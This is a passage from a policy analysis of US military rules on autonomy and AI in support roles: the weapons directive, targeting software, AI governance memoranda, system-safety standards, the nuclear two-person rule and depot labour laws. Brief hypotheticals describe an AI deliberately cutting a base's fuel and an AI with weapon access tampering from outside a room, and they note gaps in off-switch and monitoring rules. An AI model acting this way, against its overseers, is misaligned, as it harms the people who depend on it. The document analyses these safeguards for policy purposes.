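| Robots that load munitions on aircraft | Probably not | 1.1.b(2) for mobile robots, 1.1.b(7) for fixed ones | Nothing |
| Controller of a base's power grid | No | 1.1.b(7): not a weapon system | Nothing |
| Automated gun that defends a base | Yes | 1.1.a(2), with a possible exemption from senior review in 1.2.d(2) | Firing |
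| Cyber defence software that acts by itself | No | 1.1.b(1): cyberspace capabilities | Nothing |

The directive doesn't define "unarmed", but a truck carrying crates of missiles presumably still counts as unarmed, because it cannot fire them. CSIS reports that uncrewed systems in Ukraine already carry supplies, evacuate casualties, and lay and clear mines. The directive excludes mines themselves, but it is not obvious whether a vehicle that lays them is armed.

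A truck with a machine gun is an armed platform, but the directive applies only if the gun is at least semi-autonomous. If a soldier finds a target on a screen, aims and fires without help from software, the gun may not meet that definition. If software tracks targets or points them out to the soldier, the gun is semi-autonomous and the human judgment standard applies, but the gun does not need senior review. If the gun selects its own targets, it needs senior review unless it qualifies for the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

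None of these versions needs a driver. The Pentagon might have to test the self-driving software more thoroughly, because a wrong turn could take the gun outside the area where the commander intended to use it. But the human judgment that the directive requires would still be about the shooting, not the driving.

The directive does not cover a factory that makes ordinary shells. It does not cover the shells either, because they are unguided munitions. If the factory switched to guided munitions that could select their own targets, the directive would cover those munitions from design onwards, but still not the factory.

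The loading robots are probably the hardest of the support cases. A robot that attaches bombs to an aircraft handles live weapons, and the aircraft cannot rearm without it or a human crew. Under the broad dictionary definition, the robot might therefore be part of the aircraft's weapon system. But it cannot aim or release a bomb, so by itself it is an unarmed machine.

Loading affects what happens in an attack. If the robot attaches a 2,000-pound bomb when the plan called for a 500-pound one, people in the next building may die. A commander needs to know what the aircraft is carrying to exercise judgment over the attack, but this doesn't require people to attach the bomb. The directive also requires people who operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow weapon safety rules for preventing accidents. The directive itself doesn't require a human loading crew, though those rules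 might.

**The power-grid controller.** Suppose software running a base's grid cut power to its air-defence radar during an attack. The radar would have failed under the directive's definition, which includes any loss of intended function. But the duty to minimise failures is a duty to reduce unintended engagements, and a gun that stops firing because it has lost its radar is not attacking the wrong target. The directive therefore gives no reason to keep a person at the grid controls. The grid may be the most important of the seven systems for supporters of a human-operation mandate, because their argument depends on AI needing people to keep the electricity on.

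The directive covers the base-defence gun, but may exempt it as an operator-supervised weapon that defends a base. Pressure to deploy such weapons is growing. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". He also wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

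Nothing in Vincent's account suggests that the memo changed Directive 3000.09, though the directive could be called a self-imposed restriction. The memo still requires legal reviews, which officials must send to the Pentagon's general counsel through the counter-drone task force.

The exemption may not cover defences against the drones that worry base commanders. Vincent reports a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases, which has raised fears of foreign surveillance. A drone that hovers and films is not clearly making the "time-critical or saturation" attack that the exemption requires, so a gun that shot down such drones by itself might need senior review. An automatic jammer could skip that review, because the directive also exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons that target equipment, whether or not an operator supervises them. Its designers would still have to allow for human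 judgment.

The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, whether they are used for defence or attack. Software that blocks an intruder is therefore outside it, and so is software that breaks into a foreign power station and shuts it down. Without the exclusion, such an attack might have counted as non-kinetic force. Cyber weapons were already exempt from the senior review before the 2023 revision, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates that revision, gave them as an example of exempt systems. The directive does require cybersecurity testing for the weapons it covers, but this is meant to protect those weapons, not to govern cyber operations.

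### Software that finds and ranks targets

Armies increasingly use targeting software that is separate from any weapon. It may combine drone video with satellite images and other data, mark possible targets, rank them, and suggest which unit should attack. The Pentagon's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which CSIS describes as built for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, meaning a formal acquisition program.

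The directive clearly covers software that ranks targets inside a semi-autonomous weapon. Its coverage is less clear when similar software runs on a server at headquarters and sends its ranked list to many units. If an officer chooses targets from the list, the software isn't an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't attack anything. It might count as "related equipment" for the weapons it serves, which would make it part of a semi-autonomous weapon system. But one could also call it intelligence software that belongs to no particular weapon, which would put it outside the directive.

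The broad dictionary definition matters more for targeting software than it did for trucks. No exclusion mentions targeting software by name, and ranking targets directly affects the use of force. An officer with a long list and little time may approve most of what the software suggests. A weapon that attacks those targets is still semi-autonomous because a person selected them, so it does not need senior review. If the directive doesn't cover the software either, it doesn't require anyone to check whether the officer had enough time and information to disagree with the software. A mistake in shared software could also affect every unit that uses it, rather than just one model of drone.

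CSIS proposes to define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The agent could be inside a munition or could be software that commands munitions. CSIS argues that this follows from the directive's approach, since the existing definition depends on what the operator does and not on what the system is made of. It adds that NSPM-11 requires people to be able to monitor and correct AI systems as well as the munitions those systems direct.

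CSIS expects such software to take over more decisions because drone warfare uses so many people. It says that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that a single attack with a small drone can take three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. Software could reduce that number, but people cannot approve every step if one program directs thousands of drones. CSIS calls for the Pentagon to experiment with autonomy now, in training and exercises, and argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Its definition would bring the software under testing and accountability rules while the military developed it faster.

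The proposal's scope is unclear because CSIS describes it in two ways. The proposed definition covers only software that can select and engage targets, which would exclude a program that ranks targets and leaves the attack to people. But CSIS also writes that the directive would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include the ranking program, and perhaps a program that decides which artillery unit gets the last shells.

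CSIS probably doesn't mean to include supply, since its paper is about the "kill chain", the steps from detecting a target to attacking it. But if the Pentagon adopted the looser wording, the argument for applying the directive to logistics software would be stronger. The wording would also be hard to limit, because most of what an army does can contribute to destruction, and three senior officials could not review all of it.

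Tan, writing for Just Security, wants narrower changes. He would keep the existing categories and have the Pentagon explain how they apply to newer systems. His main example concerns the phrase "specific target group". In it, aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may search for the individual tanks and still count as semi-autonomous, because the operator selected the formation but the drones would now have to decide which tanks had belonged to it.

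Tan also asks the Pentagon to clarify how its present definitions apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of a military operation, which he finds unclear. Scale AI calls the use of such agents "agentic warfare" and describes agents that would propose courses of action to commanders. Tan also notes that AI in the war in Iran already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires, and that future autonomy may be in a network of weapons instead of any single one. But he does not propose classifying the software itself as a weapon system.

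The two proposals also differ on what makes a system autonomous. CSIS's definition depends on what an agent can do, while Tan gives more weight to what the military allows it to do. The defence company Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still decided whether to attack, so Tan describes the drones as semi-autonomous in use. If targeting software had an automatic mode that commanders kept switched off, it would be autonomous under CSIS's definition but might not be under Tan's approach. The current directive requires review when a weapon has a mode "intended" to work autonomously, unless another exemption applies, so whether the software needed review would depend on why the mode was included.

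CSIS has the better argument about software that selects a target and orders a drone to attack it. The decision is just as important when the code runs on a server instead of the drone, and the current definition already depends on who makes it. For software that only ranks targets, Tan's call for explicit guidance seems more useful, because CSIS's formal definition leaves such software out. But Tan does not say which category it should belong to, so under his approach the Pentagon could still leave it outside the directive.

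Neither proposal would require that people do the work of transport, arms production or running bases. Suppose one program dispatched both attack and supply drones, and the Pentagon brought it under the directive, as CSIS recommends. Its designers would have to let commanders exercise judgment over the attacks, but the program could still send out supply drones without human approval.

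## Which Pentagon rules govern AI that is not part of a weapon?

Several sets of rules apply to the trucks, pumps and warehouse software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. They call for testing, risk assessments, officials who accept the remaining risk, and some means of switching an AI system off. None clearly requires a person to run a support function or to stand by while a machine runs it. The firmest requirement is in a September 2026 software instruction, which requires a human to approve some of the changes AI makes to code.

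### An off switch, but nobody at the controls

The Pentagon's five AI ethical principles of 2020 apply to both combat and non-combat AI, including, for example, software that an army depot uses to predict when truck engines will fail. "Responsible" calls for judgment and care. "Equitable" requires staff to try to minimise unintended bias, which matters more in software that screens recruits than in the depot's software. "Traceable" means that the people involved understand the technology well enough and that others can audit its data and design. "Reliable" means that the software has a well-defined use and that engineers test it for that use throughout its life.

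The principle most relevant to human control is "governable". Engineers must build AI that does its intended job and can detect and avoid unintended consequences. They must also provide "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

The principle does not require a person to operate this off switch, so an automatic cut-off would probably satisfy it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is a little stricter because it requires that people be able to use the switch.

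An off switch is also of little use if nobody can do the job without the AI. If AI runs a base's water supply and the last person who knew how to operate the valves has retired, switching off the AI may cut off the water. The principle does not require the base to keep anyone who could take over. Supporters of a human-operation mandate consider this a serious omission, because they want people to keep the ability to run such systems as well as the authority to stop them.

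The Pentagon applies the principles through a programme called Responsible AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the programme developed. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense set six priority areas for it. A 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, divided the work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned them to Pentagon offices.

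The lines of effort are mostly administrative and are meant to produce the tools, processes and resources that staff need to apply the principles at each stage of an AI system's life. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer provides guidance, while the military services and other parts of the Pentagon find the people and money to carry it out. One of the first tasks they finished was appointing officials to lead the others. The Pentagon could complete all 64 without putting a person at a depot's controls. According to GAO, it faces collaboration and workforce problems in carrying them out.

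The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI is also meant to speed up the adoption of AI, by building trust to overcome hesitancy. This is sensible, because soldiers who distrust an AI system may ignore it even when it is right. But a plan that aims to make people comfortable with AI is unlikely to contain a rule that keeps AI out of certain jobs.

The Pentagon put more emphasis on speed in January 2026, when the Secretary of Defense issued a strategy for an "AI first" force. According to GAO, the strategy clarified that Responsible AI should use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. If a supplier's terms required human review of everything its model did, the Pentagon would presumably treat that as a reason to choose another model.

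### AI in national security systems

White House rules for government AI depend on whether the AI is part of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems mainly by their purpose. They include systems used for intelligence, cryptology or commanding forces, and equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. They also include systems protected by the procedures for classified information, and systems critical to directly carrying out military or intelligence missions, except for routine administrative and business applications such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management.

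An ordinary stock-control program in a warehouse is therefore not a national security system, though it could become one if the warehouse moved it to a classified network. The software that pumps fuel for fighter jets is harder to categorize. Fuel supply is logistics, but the jets cannot fly their missions without it, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether the software is "critical" or routine.

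President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 set rules for AI in national security systems. The Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) gave the details. It banned nine uses of AI, required precautions for others, and left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09.

Most of the bans protected civil liberties. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Two kept people involved in military decisions. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also could not remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. Neither concerned supply, factories or bases.

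The rules for "high-impact" AI were more likely to cover support functions. The Executive Office of the President defined high-impact AI as AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create significant risks to safety, among other things. It also listed uses that it presumed to be high-impact. For activities that took place within the United States, affected Americans or concerned immigration, the list incorporated an appendix to M-24-10, the civilian guidance of the time. The appendix included AI that controls electrical grids and water systems, moves robots around a workplace, or drives vehicles.

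So for a while a White House rule did cover AI that ran the power at an American base, provided the controller was part of a national security system. It is less clear how long the list applied. Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start following the precautions. But on 3 April the White House replaced M-24-10, the source of the list, and the framework had no provision for what would happen to the list in that case. The general definition of high-impact AI still applied, but agencies then had to decide for themselves whether a grid controller met it.

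The written precautions were fairly demanding. Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to assess its risks and benefits and test it in a realistic setting. Where practicable, reviewers who had not helped develop the system had to evaluate it. The agency also had to train operators, guard against overreliance on the AI, and monitor its performance afterwards.

The requirement for human involvement was looser. Agencies had to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of decisions and actions based on AI, with clear accountability and a way to refer problems to senior leaders. A base could have met this requirement by having an engineer approve each change to the power supply, or perhaps by having one review the controller's record every month. The framework set no staffing level and did not require anyone to be able to run the grid by hand.

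An agency's Chief AI Officer could also waive any of these precautions for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. One permitted reason was that a precaution would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to give reasons in writing and notify the agency's head and the President's national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon had to publish the total number of waivers each year, though not what they were for.

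President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems to produce a replacement policy within 90 days, by 3 September. The committee is an interagency body, and *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* describes its work mainly in terms of cybersecurity.

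Neither body appears to have published the replacement by early December 2026. It may still exist, because agencies do not publish every policy on national security systems, and NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex by the same deadline. The old framework ended as soon as Trump signed the memorandum, so there was a gap of up to three months even if officials met the deadline. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, a critique from a privacy group, objects that NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the old list of prohibited uses and minimum precautions.

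The rules that remain public are fairly general. The White House requires AI for national security to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This adds monitoring to the off switch in the 2020 principles, but again does not specify who should do it. The memorandum also restricts who can stop a military AI system by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can disable one without the government's knowledge and approval.

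The replacement may be stricter than this. The White House told its drafters to "maximize consistency" with the civilian guidance where appropriate, and that guidance contains specific precautions.

### Where the civilian guidance applies

The civilian guidance is now the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. It applies to federal agencies, including the military departments, but exempts AI that is part of a national security system. The Pentagon must therefore follow it for payroll, hiring and most routine logistics, but not for an intelligence database or a program that helps a general command troops.

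Oddly, this division means that a system for scheduling deliveries to an army warehouse has to meet written civilian requirements, while a more sensitive system for supplying troops in combat may fall into the gap that NSPM-11 left. The Pentagon's other rules still apply to both.

M-25-21 also sets rules for high-impact AI, meaning uses with significant effects on people's rights or safety. AI that runs safety-critical functions of infrastructure, such as an electrical grid, is presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must follow minimum practices, including testing the AI beforehand and providing human oversight suited to the use. If the AI performs badly, they must have a plan to stop using it until they fix the problem, and if they can't reduce the risk properly, they must stop using it altogether.

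An agency that must be ready to stop using an AI system has a practical reason to keep another way of doing the work. For a base's grid, that might be a few people who can run it by hand or an older automatic controller. M-25-21 leaves the choice to the agency. It also encourages agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements it describes as unnecessary, so an official who proposed a permanent human crew would probably need to show that safety required one.

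Most agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt, so the public has no official list showing whether a particular depot or power station uses AI. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. That total does not show how many are in supply or on bases, or how many are supervised by a person.

All the rules described so far are also limited to AI. A conventional controller that opens valves according to fixed instructions generally does not count as AI, even if it has replaced every worker at a fuel depot. The Pentagon's safety standard covers this kind of automation as well.

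### How the safety standard treats autonomous machines

MIL-STD-882E is the Pentagon's standard method for finding hazards in equipment and reducing them. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) applies it to equipment and infrastructure, including hardware and software, from design and production to disposal. It can therefore cover fuel pumps, warehouse robots and machines in a shell factory. When a contract requires the standard, its core sections are mandatory. The current edition is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an amended version of the 2012 text.

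Engineers first give each hazard a severity from 1 to 4. A hazard is "catastrophic" if it could kill or permanently disable someone, cause significant, irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. The next level, "critical", includes hazards that could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. "Marginal" and "negligible" cover lesser harm.

They then estimate how likely an accident is, from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one chance in a million. Severity and likelihood together determine the risk level. For example, a catastrophic accident that is likely to happen sometime in a machine's life is a high risk, while an improbable one is a medium risk. A separate level is reserved for hazards that designers have eliminated, and training or warnings cannot move a hazard to that level.

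This method does not work well for software. Engineers can use records of broken pumps to estimate how often a pump will fail, but a new program has no such history. The Department of Defense therefore has them combine severity with how much control the software has. The more control it has, the more analysis and testing it needs. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes this use of control categories as a unique feature of the standard.

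Suppose an air base installs software to fill its fuel tanks. If a tank overflows, the vapour could ignite and kill someone, so the hazard is catastrophic. The table shows how the required work changes with the design.

| Software control category | A depot that might fit it | Minimum safety work for a catastrophic hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Autonomous | Software runs the pumps, and nothing else can stop an overflow in time | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, then test safety in depth |
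| 2. Semi-autonomous | Software runs the pumps, but a separate float switch can cut them off | The same as for category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | An operator must confirm each command, and several independent devices prevent an overflow | The same, but without analysing the code |
| 4. Influential | Software reports wear on the pumps to help an operator plan inspections | Analyse requirements and architecture, then test safety in depth |
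| 5. No safety impact | Software prints the monthly fuel bill | None |

The standard permits every design in the table, including the one where nobody can intervene. If the base wants fully autonomous pumps, its contractor must do more analysis. Adding the float switch makes the depot safer but does not reduce the required work, because categories 1 and 2 have the same requirements when a hazard is catastrophic. Having an operator confirm each command saves the cost of analysing the code, but the operator's wages could easily exceed that saving after a few years.

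Even category 3 may not require a person. Its definition calls for a "control entity", a term the standard does not define, to complete the software's command. An operator would qualify, but a second computer might too. Category 2 likewise refers to "independent safety mechanisms", and the float switch counts as one even when nobody is at the depot.

Putting a person in the process does not always lower the category either. Suppose the software only displays the fuel level, and the operator must stop the pump as soon as the display shows a full tank. If the display freezes, the tank overflows. Such software belongs in category 2, even though the operator works the pump by hand. This makes sense as safety engineering, because an operator with false information cannot prevent the accident.

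The standard's general approach also favours engineering over human attention. Designers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce it by changing the design, then add protective devices, and then add warnings. Signs, procedures, training and protective clothing come last, and designers should avoid relying on them alone for catastrophic and critical hazards.

Removing workers can reduce a hazard. The standard rates a small fire as catastrophic if it might kill the depot's only attendant, but as marginal if nobody works there and the fire would destroy $200,000 of equipment. A large explosion would still be catastrophic even with nobody there, because of its cost. For accident prevention, this is a good reason to automate dangerous work, but it conflicts with a human-operation mandate, which would keep the attendant there for reasons unrelated to fires.

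Before anyone exposes workers, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, the official with authority over that level of risk must accept the risk. For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree. If the contractor leaves out some of the work required for the autonomous pumps, the program manager must either pay for it or prepare a formal assessment so that the right official can accept a high risk. These decisions concern whether the depot may operate at all. Once officials have made them, the software can run the pumps alone, though a newly discovered hazard would need a new decision.

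The standard's methods may not suit AI. Analysing the code is especially difficult for a neural network, because most of its behaviour comes from numbers learned in training rather than from instructions an engineer can read. According to a 2023 slide presentation for NDIA, a defence industry association, the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning, and a revision was under way. A 2024 NDIA presentation listed reviewing and updating the standard among the tasks of a working group from across the services.

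The standard is also about accidents. It defines a mishap as an event that causes "unintentional" death, injury or damage, and its methods are meant to find faults and mistakes. An AI system that deliberately cut off a base's fuel would be a different problem. A float switch that the AI cannot alter would still prevent an overflow, but it would not make the AI deliver fuel.

### Human approval for code that AI writes

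The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) contains a more definite requirement for human involvement. Under paragraph 3.6, the Pentagon's components must require "human review and approval for AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functionality". The instruction has been in force since 8 September 2026 and covers almost all Pentagon software, including national security and business systems. Early research and prototypes are exempt until they move into acquisition or operational use.

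This would probably apply at the fuel depot if an AI coding tool rewrote the routine that stops the pumps when a tank is full. MIL-STD-882E uses "safety-critical" for anything whose failure could have catastrophic or critical consequences. If the components use the term the same way, a person must approve the new routine. If the tool changed only the colours on the operator's screen, the depot would still have to review and test the code, but the instruction does not expressly require a person to approve it.

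In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) pointed out that the instruction could leave personnel responsible if things go wrong. Developers remain "fully accountable" for code they generate with AI and must treat it as unverified, which gives them a reason to read it carefully. But the instruction sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many changes one person may approve in a day, so a busy reviewer could approve code after barely reading it.

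The instruction also lists "Automate to the Greatest Extent Possible" among its principles for modern software and encourages components to use AI to develop software. Its section on human approval is meant to let teams "confidently adopt AI". The Pentagon evidently wants AI to write much more of its code, with people checking the parts that could do the most damage.

The approval rule covers changes to software, not the decisions the software makes in use. For example, an AI controller can decide from minute to minute which pumps to run without writing any new code, so the rule does not require anyone to approve those decisions. Components must monitor the performance of AI while it operates, but the instruction does not require a person to do the monitoring. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as an "AI-generated change", since engineers may start the retraining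 themselves.

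## Which military jobs must be done by people, and why?

Handling nuclear weapons is the clearest case of a military job that American rules reserve for people. At least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone works on a nuclear weapon. Several statutes also control who repairs equipment, guards bases and fights fires, but they govern whether government employees or contractors do the work, so a robot that the government owned and ran would mostly satisfy them. In munitions plants, the safety rules are a reason to remove people.

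### Two people at the weapon

According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it and must never detonate otherwise. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) limits the chance that faulty components will set off a warhead in normal conditions before launch to one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime. It has no such figure for the chance that a technician will sabotage a weapon, which would be very hard to estimate. The Pentagon relies on overlapping safeguards against sabotage, including coded locks, staff screening and the two-person rule.

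The rule applies to any operation with a nuclear weapon and to certain components that the military departments designate. The two people must understand the safety and security requirements and be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020), an instruction on nuclear safety and control, explains that the rule is meant to minimise the opportunities for "a lone individual" to do something wrong to a weapon, by mistake or on purpose, and to detect any that arise.

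Suppose two technicians are replacing a part in a bomb. They work in a "no-lone zone", where nobody may be alone, and the guard who controls the entrance does not count as one of the two. Both technicians have passed the Pentagon's reliability screening and know the task well enough to notice a wrong step promptly. If one starts a wrong step, the other must stop it immediately and report it. They keep watching each other until authorised colleagues relieve them or they have secured the bomb. An electrician without these qualifications may enter only with two qualified escorts, so one technician may not be alone there with the electrician.

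The Air Force also bars people from these teams if they have access to certain secrets about how to bypass a weapon's protections. In missile silos, the equipment helps enforce the rule. *Two-man rule*, an entry on the reference site The President and the Bomb, gives the example of two keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both in time.

The rule allows a team member to go out of sight briefly if the task requires it. Crews may also depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon, but a war exercise does not count as an emergency.

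Kokotajlo's scenario, in which workers follow an AI's instructions without understanding what they are building, would be hard to reproduce here because somebody who cannot recognise a wrong step does not count as one of the two people required.

### Would the two-person rule stop a robot?

The Pentagon's manual requires two people to be present during "any operation", but they do not have to do the work by hand. A robot could tighten the bolts on a bomb while two qualified people watched, provided the Air Force had certified the robot and its software. It could do this with nobody in the room only if a specific safety rule for that weapon allowed it.

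The Air Force's definition of a violation is less helpful. Staff must report one when a lone individual in a no-lone zone has had the chance to tamper with or damage a weapon. This rule is evidently aimed at rogue people, and a robot is presumably not an "individual". If a robot worked on a bomb by itself, that would violate the Pentagon's manual, but Air Force staff might not have to report it.

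The rules also allow equipment to replace people in some situations. The Air Force can store certified critical components, such as parts that carry launch codes, without two people watching them. One method uses a two-lock vault that no single person can open, plus motion and door sensors that alert a guard elsewhere. Another uses seals that show whether anyone has tampered with the component. Approved tamper indicators can also replace the two-person team during transport.

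These substitutes work because nobody is supposed to touch a stored component, so any contact is suspicious. During maintenance, people have to touch the weapon, and a seal cannot show whether they are doing what they should. Software that monitored the technicians through cameras might eventually be able to check this. The Pentagon would then have to decide whether it required the second person only to detect errors, in which case a camera might be enough, or because it wanted a person who could refuse to take part.

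In 2014, the manual's fourth basic standard called for "adequate security" of nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) rewrote that standard to cover unauthorised access and actions "by physical or digital means". The two-person rule is still necessary, but it protects only against threats that the two people can see, and they might not notice a hacker, or an AI system with access to a weapon's electronics, attempting such an action from outside the room. The 2024 instruction therefore adds cybersecurity and checks on suppliers to the older safeguards.

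### Carrying out a launch order

Congress' defence act for fiscal 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*) makes it U.S. policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. These include the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

The section does not define "positive human actions", but a missile crew turning its keys would presumably qualify. Software that launched a missile by itself after verifying the President's order would go against the policy, though it is not obvious that software that warned the President of an attack or recommended a response would. Congress listed early warning among the areas where AI could help, but asked for "particular care" that AI did not make nuclear forces easier to compromise.

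*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, describes the section as ensuring that people keep the final authorisation for nuclear use. The section's wording is narrower and protects human action in executing the President's decision. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction states that the President is the "sole authority" for using nuclear weapons.

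Section 1638 is part of a statute, so the Pentagon cannot repeal it. But it does not prohibit any particular system, assign any official a task or set a penalty, and it uses "should", a weak verb for a law. It also treats human action in a nuclear launch as an existing principle, so it depends on other rules to define who must do what.

It has become more important since June 2026, when Trump rescinded the Biden-era framework that had banned removing people from actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear weapons. The main AI provisions that the Institute for Law & AI identifies in the following year's defence act deal with other matters, such as creating a committee to make policy on advanced AI and requiring a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses.

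### Who repairs the equipment

The Pentagon overhauls engines, vehicles and aircraft in large workshops called depots. Section 2464 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the Pentagon to keep a "core logistics capability" that the government owns and operates, "including Government personnel". The law is meant to give the armed forces "a ready and controlled source of technical competence" in a war or other emergency, when a private company might already have closed its workshop or switched to better customers.

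The Secretary of Defense decides which capabilities are core. Government depots must do the work needed to maintain them, and must get enough of it in peacetime to stay competent. The law excludes nuclear aircraft carriers, certain secret programmes and ordinary commercial products. The Secretary can open core work to contractors if national defence no longer requires the government to do it. To do so, the Secretary must make that determination, report it to Congress and wait for 30 days of continuous session.

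Under a second law, Section 2466 of the U.S. Code (*Limitations on the performance of depot-level maintenance of materiel*), a military department may spend at most 50 percent of its yearly depot maintenance funds on contractors. The rest must pay for work by Pentagon employees. Congress raised the limit from 40 percent in 1997. The Secretary of Defense can waive it for a year on national security grounds, but must make that decision personally and notify Congress.

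Suppose an Army depot that overhauls tank engines buys robots to replace half of its 400 mechanics, and the other 200 run the robots. The depot still complies with the core logistics law, because the government owns the depot and the robots, and government personnel operate them. The law sets no minimum number of personnel.

The lost jobs would probably show up in the Pentagon's reports, because every two years it must tell Congress its core repair needs and workloads in "direct labor hours". If the workload fell below the requirement, the Pentagon would have to explain the shortfall and plan to correct or mitigate it. But it could also lower the requirement, arguing that each engine now took fewer hours of labour. That would fit with Congress's 1994 finding that it was appropriate to manage depot employees according to the work needed and the money available.

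Using robots in its own depots could put the Army over the 50 percent limit on contractors, even if contractors get no more money than before. Say the Army's yearly budget for depot maintenance is $1 billion, of which contractors get $480 million, or 48 percent. If the robots save $60 million and the next year's budget falls to $940 million, the contractors' $480 million becomes 51 percent. The Army would then have to bring at least $10 million of contracted work back into its depots or get a waiver. This would not necessarily save any mechanic's job, since the robots could do the extra work.

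The result is different if a company owns and runs the robots.

| Rule | The depot buys the robots and its own staff run them | A company supplies the robots and runs them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core logistics law | Met | Probably broken, if the work is core |
| 50 percent limit on contractors | Met, unless savings push contractors' share above half | The company's fees count towards the contractors' half |
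| Ban on contracting out guards and firefighters | Does not apply to mechanics | Does not apply to mechanics |
| Workforce-mix instruction | No contractor takes over the work, so no check before contracting | Officials must first determine that contractors may do the work |

A depot with no people would be harder to justify. The phrase "including Government personnel" suggests that a depot must have some staff, and the money not spent on contractors must pay for work "by employees". A lawyer could use these phrases to argue for a minimum crew, but that might mean only a handful of people, who would not have to know how to overhaul an engine if the robots stopped. The stronger argument is about "technical competence", because a depot whose staff cannot repair anything on their own may be useless in an emergency that disables its software. The law leaves the Secretary to decide what competence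 requires.

Congress may limit cuts to Army depots' workloads without limiting the use of robots there. A summary of subcommittee proposals in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a rule that the Army could not cut a depot's workload by more than 10 percent before telling Congress how it planned to move other work there. The same section would require the Army to speed up the modernisation of its depots and factories. A depot could meet both requirements by doing as much work as before with fewer people.

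### Guards, firefighters and government decisions

Section 2465 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code prohibits the Pentagon from paying contractors to guard its bases or fight fires on them. Exceptions include foreign bases where using soldiers instead would reduce their readiness, and fire crews hired for up to a year while military firefighters are deployed. The ban also does not apply to installations that the government owns but a private company operates, which can include arms plants.

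A base could legally buy patrol robots and have its own staff monitor them, because it would be buying equipment. But if it paid a security company to patrol the fence with the company's robots, it would be contracting out the guarding, which the law forbids even if the company sends no people. The House proposals include a three-year trial of uncrewed firefighting aircraft on military bases, so at least some legislators see no conflict between the ban and automation.

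The Pentagon also has a general procedure for deciding who does what. The Department of Defense's *Policy and Procedures for Determining Workforce Mix* (2017) sorts work into three categories:

- "inherently governmental" work, which only government personnel may do
- commercial work that the Pentagon nevertheless keeps away from contractors
- commercial work that contractors may do

Officials also use the instruction to choose between soldiers and civilian employees. *Optimizing Total Force Management*, a study by the research organisation CNA, says the term "workforce mix" can mislead because the policy is more directly about identifying the right source of labour. The Pentagon last amended the instruction in December 2017, and it was still on the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, in 2026.

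Inherently governmental work sounds like work that a person must do. A policy letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP, 2011) sets the rules for the whole government. The Congressional Research Service's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* explains that a function can qualify under the letter either by its nature or because it involves exercising discretion on the government's behalf. Commanding troops is an example. The letter's examples include certain security functions but not routine building security.

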